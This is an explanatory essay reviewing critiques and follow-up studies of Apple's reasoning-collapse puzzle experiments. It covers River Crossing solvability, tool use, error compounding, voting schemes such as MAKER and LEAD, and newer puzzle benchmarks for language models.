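In River Crossing, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Lawsen pointed out that with a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more actor-agent pairs, and that a model would score zero on those puzzles whatever it answered.

An actor can be on a bank without their own agent only if no agents are there. So when there are agents on both banks, each bank must hold only complete pairs of an actor and their own agent.

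Suppose three actors have crossed and their three agents then row over to join them. Someone now has to bring the boat back. Anyone who returned without their partner would break the rule on one bank or the other, and sending all three agents back would only undo the last crossing. So one complete pair must return, which leaves two pairs across. Sending pairs over one at a time makes no progress, because the boat can't hold two pairs and a pair has to come back each time. The only other option is for all the remaining agents to cross together, so that no agent is left on the near bank. The boat holds three people, so this is possible with five pairs, when three agents remain, but not with six, when four remain.

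It isn't certain that the models Apple tested faced these impossible puzzles. According to the main text of the June version, all the larger puzzles used a three-person boat, but a reader of Chan's post noticed that the paper's appendix mentioned this boat only for puzzles with up to five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that six or more pairs require a four-person boat, which changes the structure of the puzzle and makes it less suitable for testing planning. They don't say which boat they had used. The November version stops at five pairs.

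Removing the larger puzzles doesn't change the main result, because accuracy was already near zero at three pairs. Lawsen also wrote that models lost points for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but gave no example. Khan and colleagues found the opposite error in OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, which, without tools, sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible".

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable River Crossing puzzles, with ten attempts at each. It reliably solved a puzzle with 100 actor-agent pairs and a boat for four. A boat that size makes the puzzle easy, however many pairs there are. Two pairs row over, one pair rows back, and they repeat this until everyone is across, so no actor is ever separated from their agent. The method takes 2N − 3 crossings for N pairs, or 197 for 100 pairs. Gemini's success shows that it could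 find a simple routine and keep to it for about 200 moves, which is impressive given how it did on the Tower of Hanoi. But this puzzle isn't a harder version of the ones that the models in Apple's test failed.

Gemini had its lowest success rate and used the most tokens on puzzles with four and five pairs and a boat for three. Five pairs is the most that a boat for three can get across, and the solution has to pass through the one narrow opening described above. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of this puzzle's difficulty.

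"Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking" attributes Apple's River Crossing failures to unsolvable puzzles, but this doesn't explain all of them. The models Apple tested also collapsed on the three-pair puzzle with a two-person boat, which was solvable in both studies. Gemini had little trouble with that puzzle or the others that use a two-person boat, so the different results must come from the models or from small changes to the prompts.

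The unusual wording may also explain the three-pair failures. Chan reports that models did much better on this puzzle under its traditional names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals". Claude sometimes gave the correct answer even though its working had failed to reach one, which suggests that it remembered the solution. Chan mentions this only in a footnote, without figures. If it holds up, it supports Apple's suspicion that the models rely on familiar solution patterns, because a model that could work out the answer from the rules wouldn't need the familiar name.

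### Asking for a program instead of moves

Lawsen also asked several models for a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote one with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen doesn't say how many attempts there were, but acknowledges there were too few for a statistical test.

The result is easy to believe, but writing a recursive program is a very different task from working through the moves. The program is a few lines long and is the same for 3 disks as for 15. It is also a standard programming exercise, so models have seen many copies of it. The test confirms that they know the method, which Claude also stated correctly in Chan's rerun, but not that they can carry it out.

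Shojaee and colleagues defend their decision not to allow tools by arguing that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one would show nothing about how a model explores a problem or carries out steps. They compare their test to a math exam that requires students to integrate by hand even though software could do it instantly. Marcus had made the same comparison in June. They also cite the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone answers questions in Chinese by following written rules without understanding the language.

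These are good reasons for running a test without tools. But the appendix also raises the question of how a model that can't reliably carry out steps on its own could write complex code or coordinate several tools. Experiments by Khan and colleagues provide some evidence on this. Without tools, o4-mini failed on five pairs with a boat for three. When it could run Python code, it solved the same puzzle by writing a program that searched through the possible positions. It also solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four, where a full search would have taken too long. Its first plan failed when it simulated the crossing, so it switched to moving people in pairs and checked that this worked before answering.

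The non-reasoning model GPT-4o had the same tool but failed on the 20-pair puzzle. It wrote a program based on a faulty plan and did not detect that the resulting moves broke the rules. So the tool alone was not enough, and o4-mini also had to check and revise its plan to succeed. This evidence comes from a few conversations, not a controlled experiment, but the five-pair comparison is informative because only the tool changed.

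Marcus sees the models' success with code as support for combining neural networks with symbolic programs, since the models needed code to solve the puzzles reliably. Chan asks why anyone should judge a language model alone when chatbots already come with a code interpreter. These positions are compatible, because the puzzles show a weakness in the model without tools, and code can make up for it when a model can describe the task as a program. Apple's results don't imply that a system with tools has the same limit.

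### Randomness in the output

Critics suggested that chance might explain the collapse, because models choose tokens partly at random and one unlucky choice could ruin a long solution. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. The model still collapsed on every puzzle.

On two of the puzzles it did worse than before:

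| Puzzle | Temperature 1 | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 18.2% at 8 disks, collapse at 9 | Collapse at 8 disks |
| Blocks World | 44.1% at 4 blocks, collapse at 30 | Collapse at 4 blocks |

This rules out random choice as the main cause. But the appendix's claim that the failures came at roughly the same points in all puzzles doesn't fit its own figures for Blocks World, where the collapse moved from 30 blocks to 4.

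The test also doesn't rule out the possibility that a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long solution, because errors don't have to come from random sampling. If the most probable token is wrong at any point, a model at temperature zero will make that mistake on every run. Each size of these two puzzles has a single starting position, and the model should give nearly the same response to it every time, so the result for each size is close to a single success or failure.

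### Why supplying an algorithm didn't help

Chan and Goedecke both thought that pseudocode for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference because the models already knew the algorithm. The November appendix responds to this objection with an experiment on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. It argues that if familiarity were the reason, supplying a method for this puzzle should have helped, but it didn't.

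That argument works only if the supplied method spares the model the work of finding the solution, and the method for Checker Jumping doesn't. The pseudocode scans the board from left to right, trying to move each red checker one or two squares right and each blue checker one or two squares left. It passes every attempt to a procedure called TryMove, which it never defines. A note then tells the model to backtrack, which means undoing moves after reaching a dead end and trying others.

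Even the puzzle with two checkers of each color requires a lot of searching. Its solution has eight moves, but a solver who follows the pseudocode in order makes 14 legal moves to find it, undoes six of them, and rejects many illegal ones. Larger boards have more dead ends. The model has to do all this in writing and keep track of which positions it has already ruled out. Following the pseudocode may well be harder than spotting the pattern in the solution.

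A much simpler set of instructions exists. At any point, each color has at most one legal move, so the instructions only need to say which color moves next. With four checkers of each color, red makes 1 move, then blue 2, red 3, blue 4, red 4, blue 4, red 3, blue 2 and red 1. These 24 moves solve the puzzle without any search. If models failed with this list in the prompt, it would be strong evidence that they can't carry out simple instructions. Apple's experiment can't show whether models failed for that reason or because the search was difficult.

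This leaves the Tower of Hanoi as the better evidence, because there the supplied method really does determine every move.

Lawsen raised a similar problem with the instructions for Blocks World. The June prompt asked for the "minimum sequence of moves", but the simulator accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution can be far harder than finding one that works, so a model that followed the prompt closely might have attempted a harder task for no extra credit. The prompt in the November version omits "minimum". The appendix of replies doesn't discuss this objection or indicate whether the authors repeated the experiment with the new wording.

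### Would people do any better?

Goedecke asks how many people could correctly write out the thousand moves for ten disks, and says nobody would conclude that those who failed were unable to reason. Chan admits to being almost certainly unable to do it and would write a program instead. Khan and colleagues argue that a person facing thousands of moves would sensibly give up, just as the models seemed to.

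Neither these critics nor Apple tested people. Marcus argues in "A knockout blow for LLMs?" that people often fail for lack of memory, which can't explain the failures of a model with gigabytes of it. The comparison is doubtful because the amount of computer memory that holds a model doesn't determine how well the model can track ten disks through a long text. But a model can reread every move it has written, so the fair comparison is with a person who has pencil and paper.

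A useful comparison with humans would give people the written rules without a physical puzzle, ask for the full list of moves in Apple's format, and count any illegal move as a failure. It would show whether the models did worse than patient adults at each puzzle size.

"Seven replies" also addresses objections that don't concern the experiments' design. Marcus rightly dismisses the complaint that the first author was an intern, since that has no bearing on the results. He answers the objection that four puzzles are too few by saying that dozens of earlier papers support the same conclusion. He also says that if the findings were already known, as some critics claimed, it is even stranger to expect such models to lead to general intelligence.

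Marcus concedes the most in his answer about larger models. He accepts that they might do better, and mentions a report that OpenAI's o3-pro could solve at least one of the puzzles some of the time. He still worries that nobody can tell in advance which model is good enough for a given task, so users have to test everything. That is a fair point about reliability, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "fundamental". If a stronger model of the same kind can solve a puzzle that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not, then the point of collapse was specific to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

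## Why do small errors ruin long step-by-step solutions?

A model can know how to solve a puzzle and still fail at it, because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a model gets each move of the Tower of Hanoi right 99.9% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the solution. Its chance of completing n moves is 0.999ⁿ, which is 77% for eight disks and 36% for ten. Small differences in accuracy per move become large ones over a long solution:

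| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

A model with 99% accuracy per move would solve most five-disk puzzles but few eight-disk ones, using the same method on both. Its accuracy can therefore collapse on longer puzzles even if it has learned the method.

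Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to ask how long a task can get before the chance of success falls to a level s. With accuracy p per step, the answer is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If every step must be right and errors are independent, a model has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% would add only 0.09 percentage points to a score on single steps, but it makes the task a model can complete half the time ten times as long. Progress can therefore appear to be slowing on short tests while the length of task a model can complete is still growing fast.

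But independent errors don't explain all of Apple's results. If errors were independent, doubling the number of moves, as adding an eighth disk roughly does, would square the chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved just under 80% of seven-disk puzzles, so it should have solved a little over 60% of eight-disk ones, but it solved almost none. The River Crossing puzzle fits even worse. To succeed only 5% of the time over its 11 moves, a model would have to get about one move in four wrong, which is not a small error rate. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", because real failures tend to cluster.

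### Errors that build up to a threshold

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that errors accumulate inside the network before any appear in the output. To produce each token, a transformer weights the earlier tokens and combines information from them, a process called attention. In a repetitive task, only a few earlier tokens matter at each step, such as two digits and a carry in addition. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that models also give a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and that the resulting errors add up as the text gets longer. The last layer picks the token closest to the computed result, so the model writes a wrong token only when the accumulated error crosses a threshold.

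With some assumptions about how the errors vary, this leads to a formula for accuracy:

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here c is the length of the task, r is a noise rate, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Γ is the gamma function, a standard integral, and γ is the same integral with a finite upper limit. The formula gives the probability that an error stays below the threshold, assuming the error has q independent, normally distributed components and its typical size grows in proportion to c.

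For q = 2 it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

The table uses r = 0.0001 and compares the result with independent errors that give the same accuracy at 100 steps.

| Length of task (c) | Threshold formula | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

The threshold formula predicts that accuracy stays near 100% for a while and then drops steeply, which is closer to what Apple saw. It also attributes errors to the network's computation rather than to the random choice of tokens, which fits the finding that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at temperature zero.

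Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The tasks included reversing a list, adding and multiplying long numbers, and choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum. They fitted r and q to the results for each model and task. The fitted curves matched the results well in most cases, but the formula for independent errors did not.

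One of the 24 combinations did not fit the curve at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition varied erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different methods at different lengths, so they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and spelled out a procedure: split the numbers into digits, reverse them, pair them up, add each pair and carry. With this prompt, Gemini's accuracy followed the curve.

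In the Tower of Hanoi test, models had to give the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks' labels shuffled so that a memorized solution wouldn't help. The prompt included a rule that determines every move, which was to write the move's number in binary, find the last 1, and move the disk that its position indicated, in a fixed direction. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and the fitted values imply that it fell to about 60% at 34 moves for DeepSeek-R1, 62 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-R1 had sometimes completed all 255 moves of Apple's eight-disk puzzle, so the shuffled labels or the unfamiliar rule probably made each move harder.

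Raju and Netrapalli conclude that accumulated noise, not a failure of reasoning, caused the collapse. The models were given the rule to follow, which is good evidence that they didn't fail for lack of a method. The fitted curve is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because a formula with two adjustable values can match many kinds of decline, and the researchers did not look inside the models. The data also don't determine how the noise builds up. Raju and Netrapalli assume that errors reinforce one another, but a version of the formula with unrelated errors, whose total grows only with the square root of c, fits about as well.

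A change to the multiplication prompt tests more directly whether models make mistakes by attending to the wrong digits. The new prompt had the model turn each number into a polynomial, which labels every digit with its place. Labels should reduce such mistakes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the new prompt did beat the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary one. But the new prompt also included an instruction to check the conversions carefully, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

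### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. Each model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. Yet even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, working without long reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

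Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong. Accuracy may have fallen because the conversation had become too long, or because the model's earlier mistakes made new ones more likely.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large non-reasoning models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect, so length alone was not much of a problem for them. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in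 keeping with what came before, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

Later work in other settings also suggests that models do worse when they can see earlier mistakes. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that small coding models did 6.1 percentage points worse when the prompt included their own failed program, while adding solutions to other problems made no difference. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), accuracy fell by 10–42% after one earlier mistake and by 24–62% after five, and models often repeated the mistake they had seen.

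With reasoning switched on, however, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to imitate the earlier text. The test also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they worked out each new turn without it.

This makes self-conditioning a doubtful explanation for Apple's results, since reasoning models collapsed there too. But it remains possible, because a model that solves a whole puzzle in one response works from text that still contains its earlier mistakes, and the Qwen3 test did not cover that situation.

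Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out its working, DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176. The limit therefore varied widely even among reasoning models released in the same year, 2025.

The paper argues that Apple mistook failures to carry out a plan for failures of reasoning. Its experiments show that models can fail at carrying out a plan even when they don't have to devise it, so this plausibly explains the Tower of Hanoi results. The experiments are weaker evidence about the other puzzles, where the model also had to find the moves. A running sum is also easier than most puzzles in that the numbers can be added in any order. The researchers therefore repeated the single-response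 test with matrix products, where order matters, and again found that written working greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete.

### A million moves without an error

If small errors are the problem, correcting them at each step should allow much longer solutions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. MAKER used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model.

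MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. Each call starts with no history, and its prompt contains the puzzle's rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy for solving the puzzle. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model must move that disk one peg to the right, or to the first peg if it is on the last. Otherwise, the model must make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model returns its move and the new position, and ordinary software passes both to the next call.

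The system makes several such calls for every move and treats the answers as votes. It accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. Suppose each vote is correct with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer, which is the worst case. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror-image sequence in which the rival wins. The winning sequence has k more correct votes than its mirror image, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. The chance of accepting the right answer is therefore

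pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

and the chance of getting all s moves right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

At 99% accuracy per vote, a lead of three votes makes the right answer a 970,299-to-1 favorite, but over a million moves the chance of solving the whole puzzle is still only about 34%. A lead of four raises the odds to about 96 million to 1 and the chance of solving the puzzle to about 99%. Each additional vote in the lead multiplies the odds by 99, so a task a thousand times as long would need a lead only one or two votes larger. GPT-4.1 mini was right about 99.9% of the time when its responses were short, and at that rate the three-vote lead that Meyerson and colleagues used is enough.

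Voting works only if the votes don't share an error. MAKER therefore discards any response that exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the required format, since both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were correct only about 90% of the time. Discarding the flagged responses had little effect on the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

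Even so, move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong answers, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and tried to move disk 13 onto disk 2, which is illegal. The wrong votes had the same move but two different resulting positions. MAKER compares both the move and the position, so it counted these votes as two different answers, which made it easier for the right answer to win.

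Shared errors may also explain why voting barely helped in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum test. The votes on each turn were all based on the same conversation, including its earlier mistakes.

MAKER shows that an unreliable model can carry out a known rule reliably for a million steps. It doesn't show that the model can plan such a solution, because the prompt gave the rule and the software tracked the position. The rule also made each call easy. The model needed only the previous move and the current position, and didn't have to work out how far the solution had got, whereas Gemini had to in Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' test. Meyerson and colleagues say they studied execution rather than the insight needed to find a strategy. They add that models usually suggest the same rule when asked for one, so finding it is probably not the obstacle for this puzzle.

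### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried using one model call per move on Checker Jumping, the puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides. In the prompt, they explained how to recognize positions that lead to a dead end and told the model to choose any legal move that avoids them. This removes the long search that Apple's pseudocode required. The table compares a voting scheme like MAKER's, in which an answer wins once it is three votes ahead, with LEAD, the method they developed to replace it.

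| Model | Checkers of each color | Moves | Solved with voting | Solved with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 always solved the puzzle with 14 checkers of each color, never with 15, and almost always with 16. Solution length can't explain that pattern. When Pushkin and Abbé sampled each move 50 times, the models made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few.

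When the model made an error on these hard steps, it had usually chosen a correct move but then miscopied the board, dropping a red checker from a long row of identical ones or adding an extra blue one. On the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, errors stayed rare on every move, which is why voting worked so well there.

Voting lowers accuracy on a step where the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If a model is right 40% of the time and the other votes all agree on one wrong answer, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer only 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten reduces that to less than 2%. Splitting the task into single moves then makes the error permanent, because each call receives only the current board. Once a checker is missing, no later call has the information needed to put it back.

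LEAD samples several answers for the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, it gives the model a little more context by having it write out eight moves in a row, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It keeps only the sequences that agree with the move already made, then chooses the next move by vote. Looking ahead can expose a miscopied board. Starting earlier also helps, because the same step may be easy from a different starting point. On its hardest step with 15 checkers, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started there and every time when it started two moves earlier.

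LEAD's extra reliability takes many more tokens. For o4-mini with 13 checkers, it used about 7 million tokens per attempt at a 195-move solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone. LEAD can also fail when all the first answers agree on the same error. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might prevent many of the copying errors, but they did not test this.

Other long tasks show recurring errors too. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns any text into a 128-bit code, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next. On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code got it right, which corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs produced no code, including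 some that the researchers aborted. Seven of the longer runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of 64, a pattern that independent errors would almost never produce.

Copying errors like those Pushkin and Abbé found don't explain Apple's Checker Jumping results, because such errors appear in long rows of identical checkers. The models Apple tested failed with four checkers of each color, and they only had to list the moves. They more likely had trouble finding the moves.

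### Can transformers combine steps at all?

Two years before Apple's paper, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Faith and Fate* that transformers may be inherently limited in combining simple steps into long solutions. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time.

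Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect at the sizes it had practiced but failed on larger ones, even after training on examples with the working written out. Its correct answers involved partial calculations from the training data more often than its wrong ones did. They concluded that the models matched fragments of calculations they had seen before and had not learned a general procedure.

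The paper adds a mathematical argument. Suppose a model makes an error at each step with probability ε and, after an error, returns to the right result by chance with probability at most c. As the number of steps grows, its chance of a correct final answer falls exponentially toward a limit of at most c/(c + ε). With ε = 1% and c = 0.01%, that limit is about 1%.

The argument is valid, but as Dziri and colleagues note, it applies to any system that makes errors at a steady rate and rarely recovers from them. It therefore can't reveal a weakness specific to transformers. *Faith and Fate* says that transformers can in theory express all of its tasks, and that its concern is the accumulation of errors. This makes it closer than it seems to Raju and Netrapalli's paper, which they present as an alternative to the view that transformers lack the power to express such calculations.

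Newer models make fewer errors per step. Raju and Netrapalli's fitted curve gives Gemini 2.5 Pro about 60% accuracy on products of a four-digit and an eleven-digit number, roughly what GPT-4 scored on products of three-digit numbers. Voting reduces the error rate further, to about one in a billion per move if each vote is 99.9% accurate and the errors are independent. LEAD makes recovery more likely by giving the model a chance to notice a contradiction. As long as some errors remain and recovery is rare, the system will still fail on a long enough task, but that length is not a fixed property of transformers.

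GPT-5's 2,176 additions in one response are better evidence than MAKER against the claim that transformers can't combine steps. GPT-5 had to connect the steps itself, while each call in MAKER carries out a single step and outside software connects them. The claim about matching familiar fragments is harder to dismiss. It may well be correct for the GPT-3 models that Dziri and colleagues trained, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's erratic results on ordinary addition suggest that a much stronger model may also lack a single procedure for every length.

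## Do newer models still fail as problems get longer?

Yes, but the strongest newer models start failing at much larger problem sizes, and models that can run code avoid many of the failures. No published study appears to have tested the leading models of late 2026 on all four of Apple's puzzles. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) tests all four, but on networks with 60 million and 124 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek-R1. The best evidence on large models comes from tests that resemble Apple's.

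### Nine puzzles at rising levels of difficulty

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six reasoning models, without tools, on nine kinds of puzzle. The puzzles included every Apple puzzle except Blocks World, as well as Boolean satisfiability, in which the solver must set each variable to true or false so that every statement in a list holds. Each puzzle had up to six difficulty levels, and a program checked the answers. The paper defines "collapse" as a failure to give a complete, readable answer within the model's token budget.

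| Puzzle | How far the models got |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | All solved levels 1 and 2; at level 4 all but Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed |
| River Crossing | GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed reliable throughout; the others often collapsed from level 2 |
| Checker Jumping | Several collapsed at level 2; GPT-5 Pro lasted longest |
| Water jugs | All solved levels 1 to 3; only Gemini 3 Pro solved level 4 and none solved level 5 |
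| Satisfiability | Most failed from level 3; GPT-5 Pro solved all six levels |
| Rubik's Cube | All solved levels 1 to 3; only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6 |
| Sudoku | Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved level 1; none got further |

The study also included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had also tested. It typically failed between levels 1 and 3 on puzzles with many constraints or many steps, whereas GPT-5 Pro reached level 5 or 6 on most puzzles. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. The newer models still failed, but at much higher levels than the early 2025 model.

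Utsho and colleagues conclude that models get furthest on the Tower of Hanoi and fail early on puzzles with many interacting constraints. They attribute this to the repeating pattern in a Tower of Hanoi solution, which a model can extend without searching. Sudoku has no such pattern. Each digit rules out the same digit in 20 other cells, and a wrong choice may not cause a contradiction until much later. The models often broke rules they had stated correctly.

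This explanation is plausible, but the results only partly support it. GPT-5 Pro solved satisfiability problems at the highest level, yet collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi at level 4. The levels may also not be comparable across puzzles. The researchers meant level 4 to be about equally hard in every puzzle, but had no independent measure of difficulty. They also kept the token budget the same at every level, so some collapses on long puzzles may have happened because the model ran out of tokens or stopped before finishing. The results on Apple's largest puzzles have the same ambiguity.

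The paper also treats a sudden drop in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching, on the grounds that real algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually. But a solver that follows the right algorithm can fail just as suddenly on the Tower of Hanoi because of small errors.

### A hidden formula, one term at a time

A model that solves the Tower of Hanoi may be recalling a known method. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) avoids this problem by testing models on random formulas, so they can't have seen the answers.

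The formulas combine bits, which are 0 or 1, using exclusive-or (written ⊕). The exclusive-or of several bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Applying the same bit twice cancels it, since x ⊕ x = 0. Each hidden formula has the form

output = s₁M₁ ⊕ s₂M₂ ⊕ … ⊕ sₙMₙ

Each s is a switch that turns its term on or off. Each M equals 1 only if three particular bits out of twelve are all 1. At depth g, the model receives the first g terms and 32 examples of inputs with their outputs. In these examples, the switch for the next term is always on, all later switches are off, and the earlier ones are random. The model must name the three bits in the next term. There are 220 possibilities, so a random guess is right 0.45% of the time.

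A smaller version shows what this involves. Suppose there are four bits, A to D, and each term uses two of them. The model knows the first term, which is 1 when its switch, A and B are all 1. It must find the second term from these examples:

| Switch | A | B | C | D | Output | Known term | Output ⊕ known term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
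| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model gets only the first six columns. To find the new term, it has to work out the known term in each row and cancel it, which gives the last column. That column is 1 in the first and third rows, and the only bits that are 1 in both are A and C, so the new term is "A and C". A solver that ignored the known term and looked only at the outputs would wrongly choose "A and D", which fits all four rows.

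Deeper problems have more known terms to cancel. About half the earlier switches are on in each example, so canceling them in all 32 examples takes about 240 checks at depth 15 and about 2,000 at depth 127. Skipping some terms doesn't work. Koplow and colleagues simulated ideal solvers that lacked part of the information, and none could solve the problem at depth 31 or beyond.

They then tested two frontier models, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, with and without a tool for running code:

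| Depth | Sol 5.6, no code | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Server errors prevented four more of Sol's attempts with code at depth 255. Even if those attempts count as failures, Sol succeeded 88% of the time with code, compared with 1% without it.

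Here, greater "depth" means more exact calculation behind a single answer. The model finds only one term of a formula, and the researchers supply all the earlier terms correctly, so mistakes can't carry over from one term to the next.

Koplow and colleagues interpret the collapse as a failure to reason about problems unlike those in the training data, but the length of the calculation may be enough to explain it. Two thousand checks is about the number of additions GPT-5 could do in one response in Sinha, Arun and colleagues' running-sum test, and each check here involves looking up several bits. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare this task with an equally long but familiar calculation. Koplow and colleagues also did not test the frontier models at depths between 15 and 127, so the point where their accuracy collapses is unknown.

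### Why running code helps

Access to code might help because it gives a model extra turns to revise its answer. Writing a program may also lead the model to a better method, or the benefit may come from having a computer carry out the steps.

Koplow and colleagues separated these possibilities with two small reasoning models from the Qwen3 family, not with Sol or Opus. Each model first found a term at depth 31 using code. The researchers then switched off code execution, left the successful program and its output in the conversation, and gave the model new examples for the next term. Each model could make one prediction and revise it three times. Neither did better than guessing. The smaller model scored 0.2% at first and 0% after its revisions, while the larger stayed at 0.4%.

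So for these models the benefit came from running the program. Having a working program in the prompt did not help when they had to carry out its steps themselves, much as the models Apple tested did no better on the Tower of Hanoi when the prompt included the algorithm. It is reasonable to expect the same of Sol and Opus at depth 127, but nobody has reported that experiment.

When the models could run code, the larger Qwen3 model often needed only one run at depth 127, but the smaller one needed several rounds of running its program, reading the result and correcting the code. At depth 31, using code raised the total number of tokens by at most about 35%, and the larger models often used fewer tokens with code than without it.

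### Chains of equalities

Newer reasoning models can also do well without code. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of equalities between variables and asked whether two of the variables must be equal. For example, if a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c. The model has to find a chain of equalities that links the two variables, or establish that there isn't one. The researchers used up to 144 variables and varied how many pairs the list linked directly.

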